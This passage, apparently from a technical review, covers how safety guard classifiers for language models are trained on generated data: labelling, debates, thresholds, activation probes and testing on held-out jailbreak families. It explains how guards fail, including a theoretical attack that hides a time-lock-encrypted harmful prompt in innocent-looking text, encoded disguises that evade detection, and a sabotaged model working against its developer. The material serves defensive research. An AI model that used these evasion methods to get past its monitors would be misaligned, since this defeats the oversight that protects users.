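Every example needs a label before a guard can learn from it, whether the generator wrote it from a rule, disguised it or invented it as an attack. The label can come from the instruction that produced the example, from another model, from several models that vote or debate, or from people.

### How labels go wrong

The simplest option is to give each example the label the developer asked for, but that label is wrong whenever the generator doesn't follow its instructions. In an example from *BARRED*, the rule forbids disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The generator was asked for a difficult dialogue that obeyed the rule, but it wrote one in which the customer-service agent lists the coordinates of three named technicians. With the intended label, this dialogue would have taught the guard to allow what the rule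 forbids.

Labels in existing datasets also contain mistakes. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of guards for businesses, used a stronger model to recheck its labels, and the model changed about 21% of them. Most of the changes cleared items originally labelled as violations. The paper treats these changes as corrections, though a disagreement alone doesn't show which label is right.

When a single judge model labels all the training data, its mistakes end up in the labels. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, then trained classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor. They chose Llama Guard 3 because it did best among several guards on a separate test, but its F1 score averaged only 0.517 across seven categories of harm.

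The researchers took the test labels from sources other than Llama Guard 3, because otherwise a classifier that copied all its mistakes would have received a perfect score. One of their small classifiers flagged 3.8% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. The test had about 600 harmless prompts, so the difference is only about six prompts, which is weak evidence that a small classifier can improve on the model that labelled its training data. Llama Guard 3 still did better on a test of plainly worded prompts.

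### Voting and its limits

A majority vote among several judges is more accurate than a single judge if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three models each label 90% of examples correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% if they all fail on the same examples.

The Qwen team combined labels from several of its own models. The combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, but related models probably share some errors. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a guard that checks the reasoning of models that handle images, researchers labelled data with three models, from Google, Mistral and Alibaba. After the researchers excluded cases in which all three models disagreed, the majority label matched the human experts' label 97% of the time.

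Leaving out such cases makes the result look better than it is, because votes tend to be least reliable on difficult examples. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) measures this on mathematics problems with known answers. A small Qwen model attempted each problem eight times, and the researchers took its most common answer if at least half of the attempts agreed. This answer was right 87% of the time over all 29,434 problems, but only 69% of the time on the 9,218 problems where the model was unsure. Repeated attempts by one model differ from votes by a panel of judges, and solving mathematics problems differs from judging harm. But the same problem probably affects guard classifiers, because correct labels matter most for borderline examples.

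Developers handle disputed examples in several ways. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) discards an example when a panel of models confidently rejects its intended label. Like SingGuard's checks, this also removes any disguised attack that the panel fails to recognise. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted a label for its dataset only if three models agreed on both the verdict and the type of harm. This settled 20,133 examples, and human experts decided the rest.

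A developer can also record the disagreement in the labels. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a training set with a "borderline" label alongside safe and unsafe. The Qwen team trains a strict guard and a permissive guard on one half of its data, runs both on the other half, and labels the examples on which they disagree "controversial". The two guards differ only in their mix of safe and unsafe training examples. In an early experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made the guard accept some borderline prompts it had previously flagged.

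Adding judges helps little if they all lack the same information. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) tested a system for finding wrong labels on 1,000 items from a general benchmark. A single model had an F1 score of 0.48, and a group of debating models had 0.59. When the group also received a structured record of each item's context, it reached 0.99. The benchmark doesn't concern safety, but missing context can also cause errors when judges label a guard's training data. A judge that sees only "number 12, Tulip" can't detect that the shop's assistant has disclosed an address in code.

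A jury of models can also work less well than a method designed for the task. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), three models marked the unsafe words in each prompt, and a word was labelled unsafe only if all three had marked it. A classifier trained on these labels was substantially worse at identifying unsafe words than one trained on labels from the researchers' own method.

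Human raters usually have the final say on labels, but they also disagree. The raters who checked PolyGuard's translations had an agreement score of only 0.46 on whether a text was harmful. Human raters' time is probably best spent on disputed examples and the test set, where a wrong label can mislead the developer about every version of the guard.

### BARRED's debates

*BARRED*, published in April 2026 by researchers at the company Plurai, addresses two problems with training a guard only on generated data. The researchers call them diversity, meaning that the examples should cover the whole range of cases, and faithfulness, meaning that each label should be correct. For diversity, they use the method described earlier, in which a model lists the ways that cases can differ and the program samples from them. For faithfulness, they use a debate between three copies of a model, an Advocate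 and two Judges:

1. The program picks a kind of case and a target label at random, and the generator writes a borderline example with an argument for that label.
2. The Advocate defends the target label and never changes its position. One Judge is lenient and tries not to miss violations, while the other applies the rule strictly.
3. If both Judges agree with the target label, the example enters the training set. Otherwise they read the other arguments and vote once more.
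4. If they still don't both agree with it, the generator rewrites the example using their objections, and the debate starts again. After a fixed number of failures, the program discards the example.

In the GPS case, both Judges rejected the label in both rounds. The generator then rewrote the dialogue so that the agent refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead. The rewritten dialogue is a useful hard negative because it contains coordinates but breaks no rule.

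Rewriting can also remove the difficulty that made an example useful. One dialogue tested whether three similar questions about a bet, some with the meaning reversed, counted as repeating the same message. The Judges disagreed, and each switched to the other's position after hearing the arguments for it. The rewritten dialogue has only two similar questions, followed by an unrelated one, so it no longer tests the disputed point.

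GPT-5-mini served as the generator and both Judges. The researchers made 1,000 training examples for each of four rules: the repetition rule, the GPS rule, a rule on whether an assistant's research plan follows its instructions, and a rule on whether a text contains health advice. They then fine-tuned several small models and tested them on 112 to 200 human-curated examples per rule. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

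| Model | Repetition | GPS privacy | Research plan | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, untrained | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, trained | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, trained | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, instructions only | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
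| OpenAI's 20-billion safeguard model, instructions only | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The researchers say that their trained models consistently beat the alternatives. This is true of GPT-4.1-nano, which matched or beat every other model on all four human tests, but the trained Qwen models only roughly matched GPT-5-mini on the first three rules. A gap of two percentage points on these tests is at most four examples. The clear win was on health advice, where even the 3-billion-parameter guard beat the model that wrote its training data. Perhaps the debates applied the rule more consistently than GPT-5-mini did in a single reading.

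The researchers also tested the guards on generated examples whose labels a person had checked. The 14-billion-parameter guard scored 0.98 on the generated health cases and 0.85 on the human-curated ones. For GPS privacy, the scores were 0.97 and 0.85, respectively. The generated tests were built from different starting examples than the training data, but they still made the guard look better than it was.

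To measure how much the debate helped, the researchers trained a guard on the generator's unchecked first drafts. It scored 0.58 on human-curated examples, compared with 0.85 for a guard trained on debated data. When a single model criticised and revised its own drafts, the resulting guard scored 0.53. The researchers think a model without an opponent tends to reinforce its first judgement.

The difference between 0.58 and 0.85 shows that unchecked labels can nearly ruin a training set, at least when the generator deliberately writes borderline cases. It doesn't show that a debate is necessary, because the researchers did not test a simple vote by two independent judges, which would also catch many wrong labels. Over 30% of 1,350 debates about research plans involved some disagreement with the target label or between the Judges. In some of these, both Judges rejected the target label from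 the start, so a vote would have caught them.

### Hard labels and soft scores

A hard label marks an example as either harmful (1) or harmless (0). A soft label is a teacher model's score, such as 0.55. Distillation means training a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, and it can use either kind of label.

Suppose a large guard for the shop scores four requests, and the developer makes hard labels by rounding the scores.

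| Request | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|
| "Which address did you send Ana Petrov's order to?" | 0.98 | 1 |
| "Did Ana Petrov's order go to the north of the city?" | 0.55 | 1 |
| "Did Ana Petrov's order go abroad?" | 0.45 | 0 |
| "Does the green lamp come with a bulb?" | 0.01 | 0 |

The small guard's training loss for a request is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), where *q* is the label and *p* is the guard's own score. Training pushes the score up or down in proportion to *q* − *p*. If the guard scores both middle requests 0.5, this difference is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other with hard labels, but only 0.05 and −0.05 with soft labels. Hard labels therefore train the guard to give very different scores to two requests that the teacher scored almost the same, near 0.5.

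Soft labels can't correct a teacher that is confidently wrong. If it gives a disguised attack a score of 0.02, the small guard learns to let the attack through with either kind of label. A developer may also have no access to the scores. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that many of the best teachers are closed models, so developers often train on the text those models write instead. It reports that combining hard and soft labels works better than using either alone, although it covers models that write text, not guards. Lee and colleagues trained HarmAug's guard to match both its teacher's scores and the hard labels.

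Cunningham and colleagues got similar results when they trained an activation probe on a larger guard's scores instead of the hard labels from data generation, though they give no figures. The results may have been similar because they had enough data for conflicting hard labels on doubtful requests to average out, as with the shop's vague privacy rule. If so, soft labels would help most when examples are scarce. The comparison changed both the source and the form of the labels, so it doesn't isolate the value of soft scores.

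### One label for a long answer

An output classifier has to give a score after every token, but its training label covers the whole answer. Suppose two answers from the shop's assistant begin with the same polite sentence, but one then discloses an address and the other gives a tracking link. A classifier trained to predict the final label at every token will score the shared opening at 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

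Sharma and colleagues first trained the guard on each token's score separately, then gradually switched to the highest score reached so far. The highest score better reflects how the system works, because a single score above the threshold stops the answer. But training on it from the start can be unstable, because the guard then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged their probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight in training to tokens that the probe rated as harmful. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful answer then adds little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot. Each change made the probe harder to attack, and using both worked best.

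Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to complete a sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. This worked better than adding a new scoring layer to the model, probably because the model was originally trained to complete text. But they used a scoring layer for the output classifier, where it made checking each token simpler.

### The starting model and the amount of data

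Sharma and colleagues kept the data and training settings the same when they found that a base model makes the best starting point. The result held for both input and output classifiers.

The Qwen team nevertheless started from models that already followed instructions. This ability is useful because the guard receives the safety policy in its prompt. The policy also covers many common harms, so it probably conflicts less with a model's existing idea of harm than a narrow rule about chemical weapons would. The team does not report a comparison with base models, so Anthropic's result may not hold for general guards.

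Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers on subsets of different sizes and found that detection at a fixed false-positive rate rose substantially with the amount of data. But Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found no benefit from using more. A probe has far fewer parameters than a whole language model, so it probably needs fewer examples to learn all it can.

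*BARRED* suggests that a classifier for a narrow rule may need only 1,000 training examples if they are varied and correctly labelled. As the researchers increased the number of kinds of case in the training data, accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested several parts of their training method and found that only rebalancing the categories of harm made a decisive difference.

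### Ordinary traffic and the threshold

Developers usually add a pool of ordinary conversations to the training data and label all of it harmless. For their prototype, Sharma and colleagues used conversations collected to teach models which answers people prefer. A pool of real traffic will contain some harmful prompts that are wrongly labelled harmless. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, as in OpenAI's 2022 sample, a pool of 100,000 prompts would contain about 40 of them. A developer can find many of the mislabelled prompts by running an existing guard over the pool and checking the prompts with the highest scores.

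The developer needs a separate pool to set the threshold, because a guard may give unusually low scores to harmless text it saw in training. With two guards, the developer also has to set the thresholds together. If an input guard and an output guard each flag 0.3% of harmless conversations, the system blocks 0.3% if they flag the same ones and 0.6% if they flag different ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore tried many pairs of thresholds and measured the false-positive rate of the whole system.

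A public pool of conversations only approximates a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that an older pair of guards and a single exchange classifier would each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the first week on Anthropic's real traffic, the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%.

Measuring such low rates takes a large sample. Sharma and colleagues sampled 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. In a sample of that size, a guard with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag two or three conversations on average, too few for a reliable estimate. In 100,000 conversations it would flag about 50 on average, and the count in any one sample would usually fall between 36 and 64.

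Even a flag rate of 0.05% can mean that nearly all flags are false. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day and its guard flags 500 of them. If 20 of the million are attacks and the guard catches 95% of those, then 19 flags (under 4%) are correct, 481 are false, and one attack gets through.

Suppose the developer raises the threshold until the guard flags only 250 exchanges, and detection falls to 80%. The guard then catches 16 attacks and raises 234 false alarms. That is 247 fewer false alarms a day, but four attacks get through instead of one. The developer can't tell which threshold is better from the flag rate alone, since that depends on how many flagged exchanges are attacks and how much harm a missed attack could do.

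## Measuring how much of the generator's understanding the guard acquires

A guard trained on generated data may learn what the rules allow and prohibit, how to recognise a disguised request, and facts about the subject. It can learn one of these without the others, and a single overall score won't show which are missing.

### A test for each kind of understanding

Suppose the shop's guard has learned that the assistant must not disclose a customer's address. In Ireland every address has its own postcode, so an assistant that gives out a customer's postcode has disclosed the address. A guard that hasn't learned this fact about postcodes will let the answer through, however well it has learned the rule.

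| What the guard may learn | Test | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules draw the line | Plainly worded cases near the boundary, with labels from people | May the assistant confirm that a gift has arrived? |
| Recognition of disguises | The same requests in plain and disguised form, at one false-positive rate | A request for an address, in plain English and in Base64 |
| Subject knowledge | Plainly worded pairs that differ only in a technical fact | An Irish postcode, which identifies one address, and a German one, which covers a whole district |

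To find out how much of the guard's understanding came from the training data, a developer can also run each test on the guard's starting model and on the generator. If the starting model scores *a*, the trained guard *b* and the generator *c*, training has closed (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*) of the gap.

The results in *BARRED* allow this calculation for the line between harmful and harmless. On the rule about repeated messages, training raised the larger Qwen model's score from 0.48 to 0.93. Its generator scored 0.94, so training closed 98% of the gap. It closed 94% for GPS privacy and 100% for research plans, and on health advice the guard scored higher than its generator. These percentages are rough because the tests were small, but the guards clearly learned the line for narrow, plainly worded rules. Those rules require little specialist knowledge, and the test cases were not disguised.

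### A small trained guard against a large prompted model

A large model can also act as a guard without further training if the developer describes the rule in its prompt. Sharma and colleagues compared their chemical-weapons guards, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The zero-shot version received only instructions, the chain-of-thought version also wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and the 32-shot version had 32 labelled training examples in its prompt.

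The trained guards blocked the most jailbreaks, including types left out of their training. They also added the fewest refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The increase was 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so a small lead over another guard on this measure could be due to chance.

The trained guards were also the cheapest, adding 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. The researchers estimated costs from 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens per prompt and 607 per answer. The table applies their method to all four systems, at assumed list prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 for Haiku.

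| Guards | Model | Tokens the guards write per exchange | Estimated added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 24% |
| Zero-shot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 89% |
| 32-shot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 89% |
| Chain-of-thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 483 | 100% |

The 32 examples add nothing to the estimated cost because the researchers assumed that the service stores the fixed part of the prompt and reuses it for free. Most of the cost comes from reading long prompts, so training saves money mainly by letting Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, do the job.

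A smaller model made a better guard than Sonnet, which presumably knew more chemistry but had much less information about the rule. Sonnet's prompt described the forbidden content in a sentence or two and warned about disguises, but it left out the constitution's list of more than a hundred harmless topics. The trained guards had learned from many examples of those topics. A fairer comparison would put the whole constitution in Sonnet's prompt.

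A further experiment supports this explanation. Sharma and colleagues collected training examples that the zero-shot guard had misjudged and put increasing numbers of them in its prompt, half harmful and half harmless. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate generally improved. A few dozen short examples can't teach a model much chemistry, so they probably helped by showing it which content counts as harmful or how harmful content is disguised. The prompted guard still did not match the smaller trained one.

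The comparison therefore suggests that generated data conveys the rule well. Although the test consisted of jailbreaks, the comparison doesn't show that the small guard recognises disguises better than Sonnet, because lower scores on harmless prompts may have allowed the guard a lower threshold.

A prompted model's performance also depends on who writes the prompt. When comparing small guards with GPT-5.2, *Fence* used another language model to write GPT-5.2's instructions, so that the developers' own prompt writing wouldn't favour either side. An expert who revised the instructions after studying the mistakes might have narrowed the small guards' lead.

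### Guard size and expert questions

Sharma and colleagues also trained guards from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, keeping the training settings and the amount of data the same. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate rose consistently with size. For input guards, the gap in detection between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as size increased.

Since the amount of data was constant, the generator's contribution did not change, so the improvement must have come from the guards. A larger model starts with more knowledge from its initial training and can probably learn more from each example. The data may therefore contain some of the generator's knowledge about harm that a small guard cannot learn.

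Other things about the starting model matter besides its size. When Lee and colleagues trained several small language models on HarmAug's data, the base version of DeBERTa beat the large version of the older BERT. Better training can also make up for a smaller model. After improving their method, Anthropic's researchers built guards on Haiku that were at least as robust as the prototype's larger guards, with far fewer refusals.

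The clearest sign that subject knowledge transfers poorly is that the deployable guards flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. If flags were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm at the MMLU rate and a 95% chance at the GPQA rate.

Both sets contain plainly worded, harmless questions, so disguises can't explain the difference. A shortage of advanced examples would affect guards of every size, but larger guards generally flagged fewer questions from both sets when the researchers fixed robustness at 20%. So the small guards' limited knowledge of chemistry is probably part of the cause.

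That evidence has limits. A larger guard might also be better at extending a rule from school chemistry to graduate chemistry, which would be more an improvement in deciding what to block than in knowing chemistry. A robustness of 20% is also low for a working guard, and the pattern might differ at a stricter threshold. Finally, the questions measure only false alarms. To measure how often a guard misses a harmful answer because it doesn't understand the chemistry, a developer would need a test set of harmful expert answers, which is itself dangerous to keep.

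### Reading the guarded model's activations

An activation probe avoids part of this problem because it directly uses the guarded model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes each token. These contain information the model has already computed, often including what a disguised request means. A separate guard model has to infer that meaning itself.

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 that joins the activations from all layers into one list **a** and computes *p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*). It multiplies each activation by a weight in **w**, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1. Training changes only **w** and *b*.

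A probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer would need about 188,000 weights. These are far too few to store much knowledge of chemistry, so the probe has to rely on the guarded model's knowledge. The researchers estimate that a probe of this size uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

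The researchers compared the probe with two separate guards trained on the same kind of generated data, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers who had contributed nothing to the training data, with each system's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller guard and almost as well as the Haiku guard. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, which suggests that useful information is spread through the whole model. The test counted an attack as blocked if the guard flagged the answer at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, so the true success rates may be higher.

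The probe's scores also differed usefully from the other guards' scores. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of guards ranked the attack attempts by how suspicious they looked. The probe and the Haiku guard agreed less than the two separate guards did with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Separate guards apparently share more weaknesses with each other than with a probe.

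This makes the probe useful to combine with a separate guard. The researchers combined two guards by averaging their raw scores, the totals before σ converts them to probabilities. Suppose the Haiku guard gives an attack a raw score of −1 (a probability of 0.27) and the probe gives it 3 (0.95). The average is 1 (0.73), so the pair catches the attack at a threshold of 0.5. If the second guard had also given it −1, the average would have stayed at −1 and the pair would have missed the attack.

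In the test, the probe and the Haiku guard together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the two separate guards combined, which cost more to run. The researchers chose the weights in each average using the test data, which can make a combination look better than it is. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku guard, so this probably made little difference.

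Running the Haiku guard only on exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious could make the system more robust on this test set than the Haiku guard alone, while using about a hundredth of the compute.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards did, even though Claude Sonnet 4 surely knows more chemistry than the smaller models. Access to the guarded model's knowledge doesn't by itself teach a probe which requests to flag, perhaps because a weighted sum can detect that a conversation concerns dangerous chemicals without separating permitted questions from forbidden ones.

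A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer has to train another for each new model. Companies that rent a model usually can't see its activations and have to use a separate guard.

### A theoretical limit for weaker guards

No amount of training data can close every gap between a weak guard and a strong model, at least in theory. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, a guard that runs much faster than the model can't detect all the prompts that lead to harmful answers. Their proof describes an attack in four steps:

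1. The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt with a time-lock puzzle. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a large number of calculations, and each needs the result of the one before.
2. The attacker hides the encrypted message in an innocent-looking text. Language models choose words partly at random. Where a model would choose "parcel" or "order" with equal probability, the attacker lets the next encrypted bit decide. Encrypted bits look random, so the text looks like any other that the model might write.
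3. The guarded model works out the bits from the choice of words, opens the puzzle and answers the hidden prompt.
4. The guard doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the text from an innocent one.

The puzzle uses the remainder after dividing *r*^(2^*t*) by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77. Someone who knows only these numbers starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and ends with 16. The creator, who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and then compute 2^4 = 16. With a very large *n* and *t*, the creator still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do all *t* squarings in order.

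The proof applies to any guard that runs for fewer than *t* steps, regardless of its design or training. It assumes only that nobody can open such puzzles quickly, which most cryptographers consider plausible. Quantum computers could break this puzzle, but other designs might resist them.

Of the result's other assumptions, the most important in practice is that the guarded model behaves as the attack requires. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists but acknowledge that theirs is contrived. For the attack to work on an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot would have to reconstruct another model's exact word probabilities and then do a very long calculation without error. The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes become real ones, such as the flaw that let thieves take over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016.

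The assumption that the guard is faster than the model is more realistic, because developers choose small guards to save money. Two other theorems in the paper drop this assumption and cover much more powerful guards, but they assume that the model has a secret key that helps the attacker, which would happen only if someone had sabotaged the model or it was working against its developer.

The main theorem also covers only guards that read prompts. If a hidden request gets through, an output guard can still read the answer. The researchers have a separate theorem for output guards, which holds even for guards with more computing power than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output guard is easy to build. A plainly written recipe for a chemical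 weapon is closer to this easy case, although an answer in code is not.

The theorems assume that the guard has no access to the model's internals. An activation probe reads the model's activations, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Ball and colleagues conclude that guards outside the model can't guarantee safety. This supports using methods like the probe but doesn't prove that they work.

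The theorems also don't establish how often a guard will fail, and all of them are consistent with a guard that stops 99.9% of real attacks. Their practical counterpart is a disguise that the guarded model can read but its guard can't. Such disguises have so far tended to make the guarded model less capable, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find some that degrade its answers less. If guarded models become better at reading codes while guards stay small, the gap between what the two can read may widen.

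An attempt to observe such a limit directly gives only weak evidence. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several kinds of filter on a range of current models, giving each filter more and more attempts to pick a safe answer. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. But most of the filters relied on keywords and simple rules, and none was a guard trained on generated data. The researchers also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. If that method wrongly labelled 1% of safe answers as harmful, the measured rate would stay near 1% even with a perfect filter.

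### Experiments that vary the generator

The most direct way to measure what a guard gains from a stronger generator is to change the generator and keep the guard the same. Anthropic's published scaling experiments varied the guard's size, the amount of data and the number of disguises, but not the generator.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how to retrain a guard from a single example of each new type of jailbreak. A language model writes variations of the example aimed at other harmful requests, and the guard trains on these along with harmless prompts. They varied the size of that model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, while the guard was always Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion.

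Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, although the rate did not fall with every step up in capability. The number of variations mattered more. About 12% of attacks succeeded without variations, compared with about 1.3% when the generator made 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.

Lee and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared generators for HarmAug, but their largest generator had only 8 billion parameters, the same size as the smallest that Peng and colleagues tested. The tasks also differed. HarmAug's generators wrote new harmful instructions, whereas Peng and colleagues' generators had to work out how a jailbreak functioned and apply it to another request. A stronger model may have more of an advantage at imitating a complicated jailbreak than at writing a plain harmful request.

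Neither experiment isolates the effect of the generator's understanding. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results may also depend on how varied each generator's output was, how closely the generator resembled the model that wrote the original attacks, and how readily it complied despite its safety training. Both experiments also used requests about general harms, so they don't show whether training on data from a generator with more knowledge of chemistry improves the guard's own knowledge of it.

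A better experiment would train guards of three sizes on data from three generators of different strength, for nine combinations in all. Every guard would train on the same number of examples, with refusals replaced and labels from one common source, and would then be tested separately on the line, disguises and subject knowledge. If a stronger generator improved only the largest guard's subject knowledge, the smaller guards would be limited by their capacity. If it improved all three guards equally, a stronger generator would be worth using even when the guard has to stay small.

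Only a few companies could safely run this experiment on chemical weapons, but anyone could run it on a harmless technical subject such as tax law. The guard would have to separate general explanations of the law from advice on a particular person's tax return.

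## Testing the guard on attack styles left out of training

The simplest way to test a guard is to set aside a random part of the generated examples before training and test the guard on them afterward. This measures how well the guard handles more examples of the same kind, but it reveals little about how well it handles new attacks, because the same rules, generator and disguises produced both parts.

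### Why a random split flatters the guard

Suppose the shop's developer writes 1,000 requests, adds nine disguised versions of each and sets aside a random tenth of the 10,000 examples for testing. For a typical test example, the guard has trained on about eight of the other nine versions of the same request. It can therefore pass by recognising Ana Petrov's name or a phrase the generator often uses.

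*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with activation probes trained on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the data was split at random into training and test sets, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. On the other three models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

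This may be partly because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source is enough to label the prompt. But accuracy also fell on mixed datasets, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that is half attacks, though by only about one point on another. Seven standard corrections failed to close the gap. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, notes that his method tests a change of source, not attackers who adapt to the classifier.

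### How to hold out a family

A stricter test is to remove a whole family of transformations from the training data and then measure how often the guard detects attacks that use them. The generalization gap is the detection rate on familiar styles minus the rate on the held-out ones.

The developer also has to remove every combination that includes the left-out transformation. With 20 transformations and up to three in a row, leaving out one eliminates 1,065 of the 7,240 combinations. Closely related transformations should be left out of training too. If the guard trains on Base64 and the test uses another encoding with a fixed table, the test is easier than it looks. The underlying requests should also differ between training and test, or the guard may recognise a request from its other versions.

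The test also needs harmless examples in the held-out style, because otherwise a guard that flags everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a sensible split by source, with four collections of prompts for training and five others for testing. But 97% of the test prompts are attacks, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of about 0.98.

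Suppose the shop's guard detects 98% of attacks in styles it was trained on. The developer then trains four more versions, each without one family of attacks, and tests each version on the family left out.

| Family left out | Detection | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96% | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 7 |
| Encoding | 62% | 36 |
| Role play | 88% | 10 |

The guard catches a mean of 84.25% of attacks across the held-out families, but only 62% of encoding attacks, its worst result. The mean fits an attacker who picks a family at random for each attempt, but real attackers try several and stay with the one that works. If attempts were independent, an attacker making five would get at least one past the guard 10% of the time with styles seen in training, 58% with held-out families picked at random, and 91% with encoding alone.

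The developer trains the final guard on all four attack families, so the 62% estimates how that guard might handle a fifth family that is as different from those four as encoding is from the other three. It is not the detection rate customers and attackers would see. Nobody knows in advance how unusual the next attack will be, so the worst result is a safer guide than the mean.

Some of the 36 points may also come from encoded attacks being harder to catch, rather than from the style being new to the guard. To separate the two effects, the developer has to run both versions of the guard on the same encoded attacks. If the final guard, which has trained on encodings, still catches only 94% of them, then 4 of the 36 points come from the attacks being harder and 32 from the style being new.

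### When the mean hides a complete failure

Real results can be more uneven than this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal state against twelve published families of jailbreak. One detector was a simple probe trained on harmful requests and harmless instructions. The researchers set its threshold to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On a Llama 3 model, the probe caught 68.3% of attacks on average across the families, but none of the 500 prompts in one family that adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

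A filter that looks for improbable text caught all 500 of those attacks on the same model, though it averaged only 23.3% over the twelve families. The probe's weakness was therefore specific to what it had learned, and an average over families would not have shown it.

A poorly chosen threshold can also hide such failures. Another detector, on Llama 2, caught 96.5% of attacks when the researchers set its threshold using curated instructions, but it flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%. When they set the threshold using real prompts, it caught 57% of attacks.

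The researchers also tried adding examples of the missed family to the reference prompts that this detector uses for comparison. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On a Mistral model, the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the added family also fell. These detectors work differently from a separate guard trained on generated data, but the result supports retesting every family after each change.

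### Anthropic's 5,681 held-out attacks

Instead of retraining their guards once per family, Sharma and colleagues built one large set of attacks and marked the part that used methods missing from the training data. All the attacks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers composed them from building blocks of three kinds:

- jailbreak methods described in the research literature
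- new methods that Anthropic found by attacking its own prototypes
- text transformations, such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a model.

They then dropped every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Combining several disguises often garbles a request so badly that no model can answer it, even without a guard. Suppose a program composes 1,000 attacks, of which 400 work on the helpful-only model and 20 get through the guarded system. Counting all 1,000 gives an attack success rate of 2%, while counting only the 400 gives 5%.

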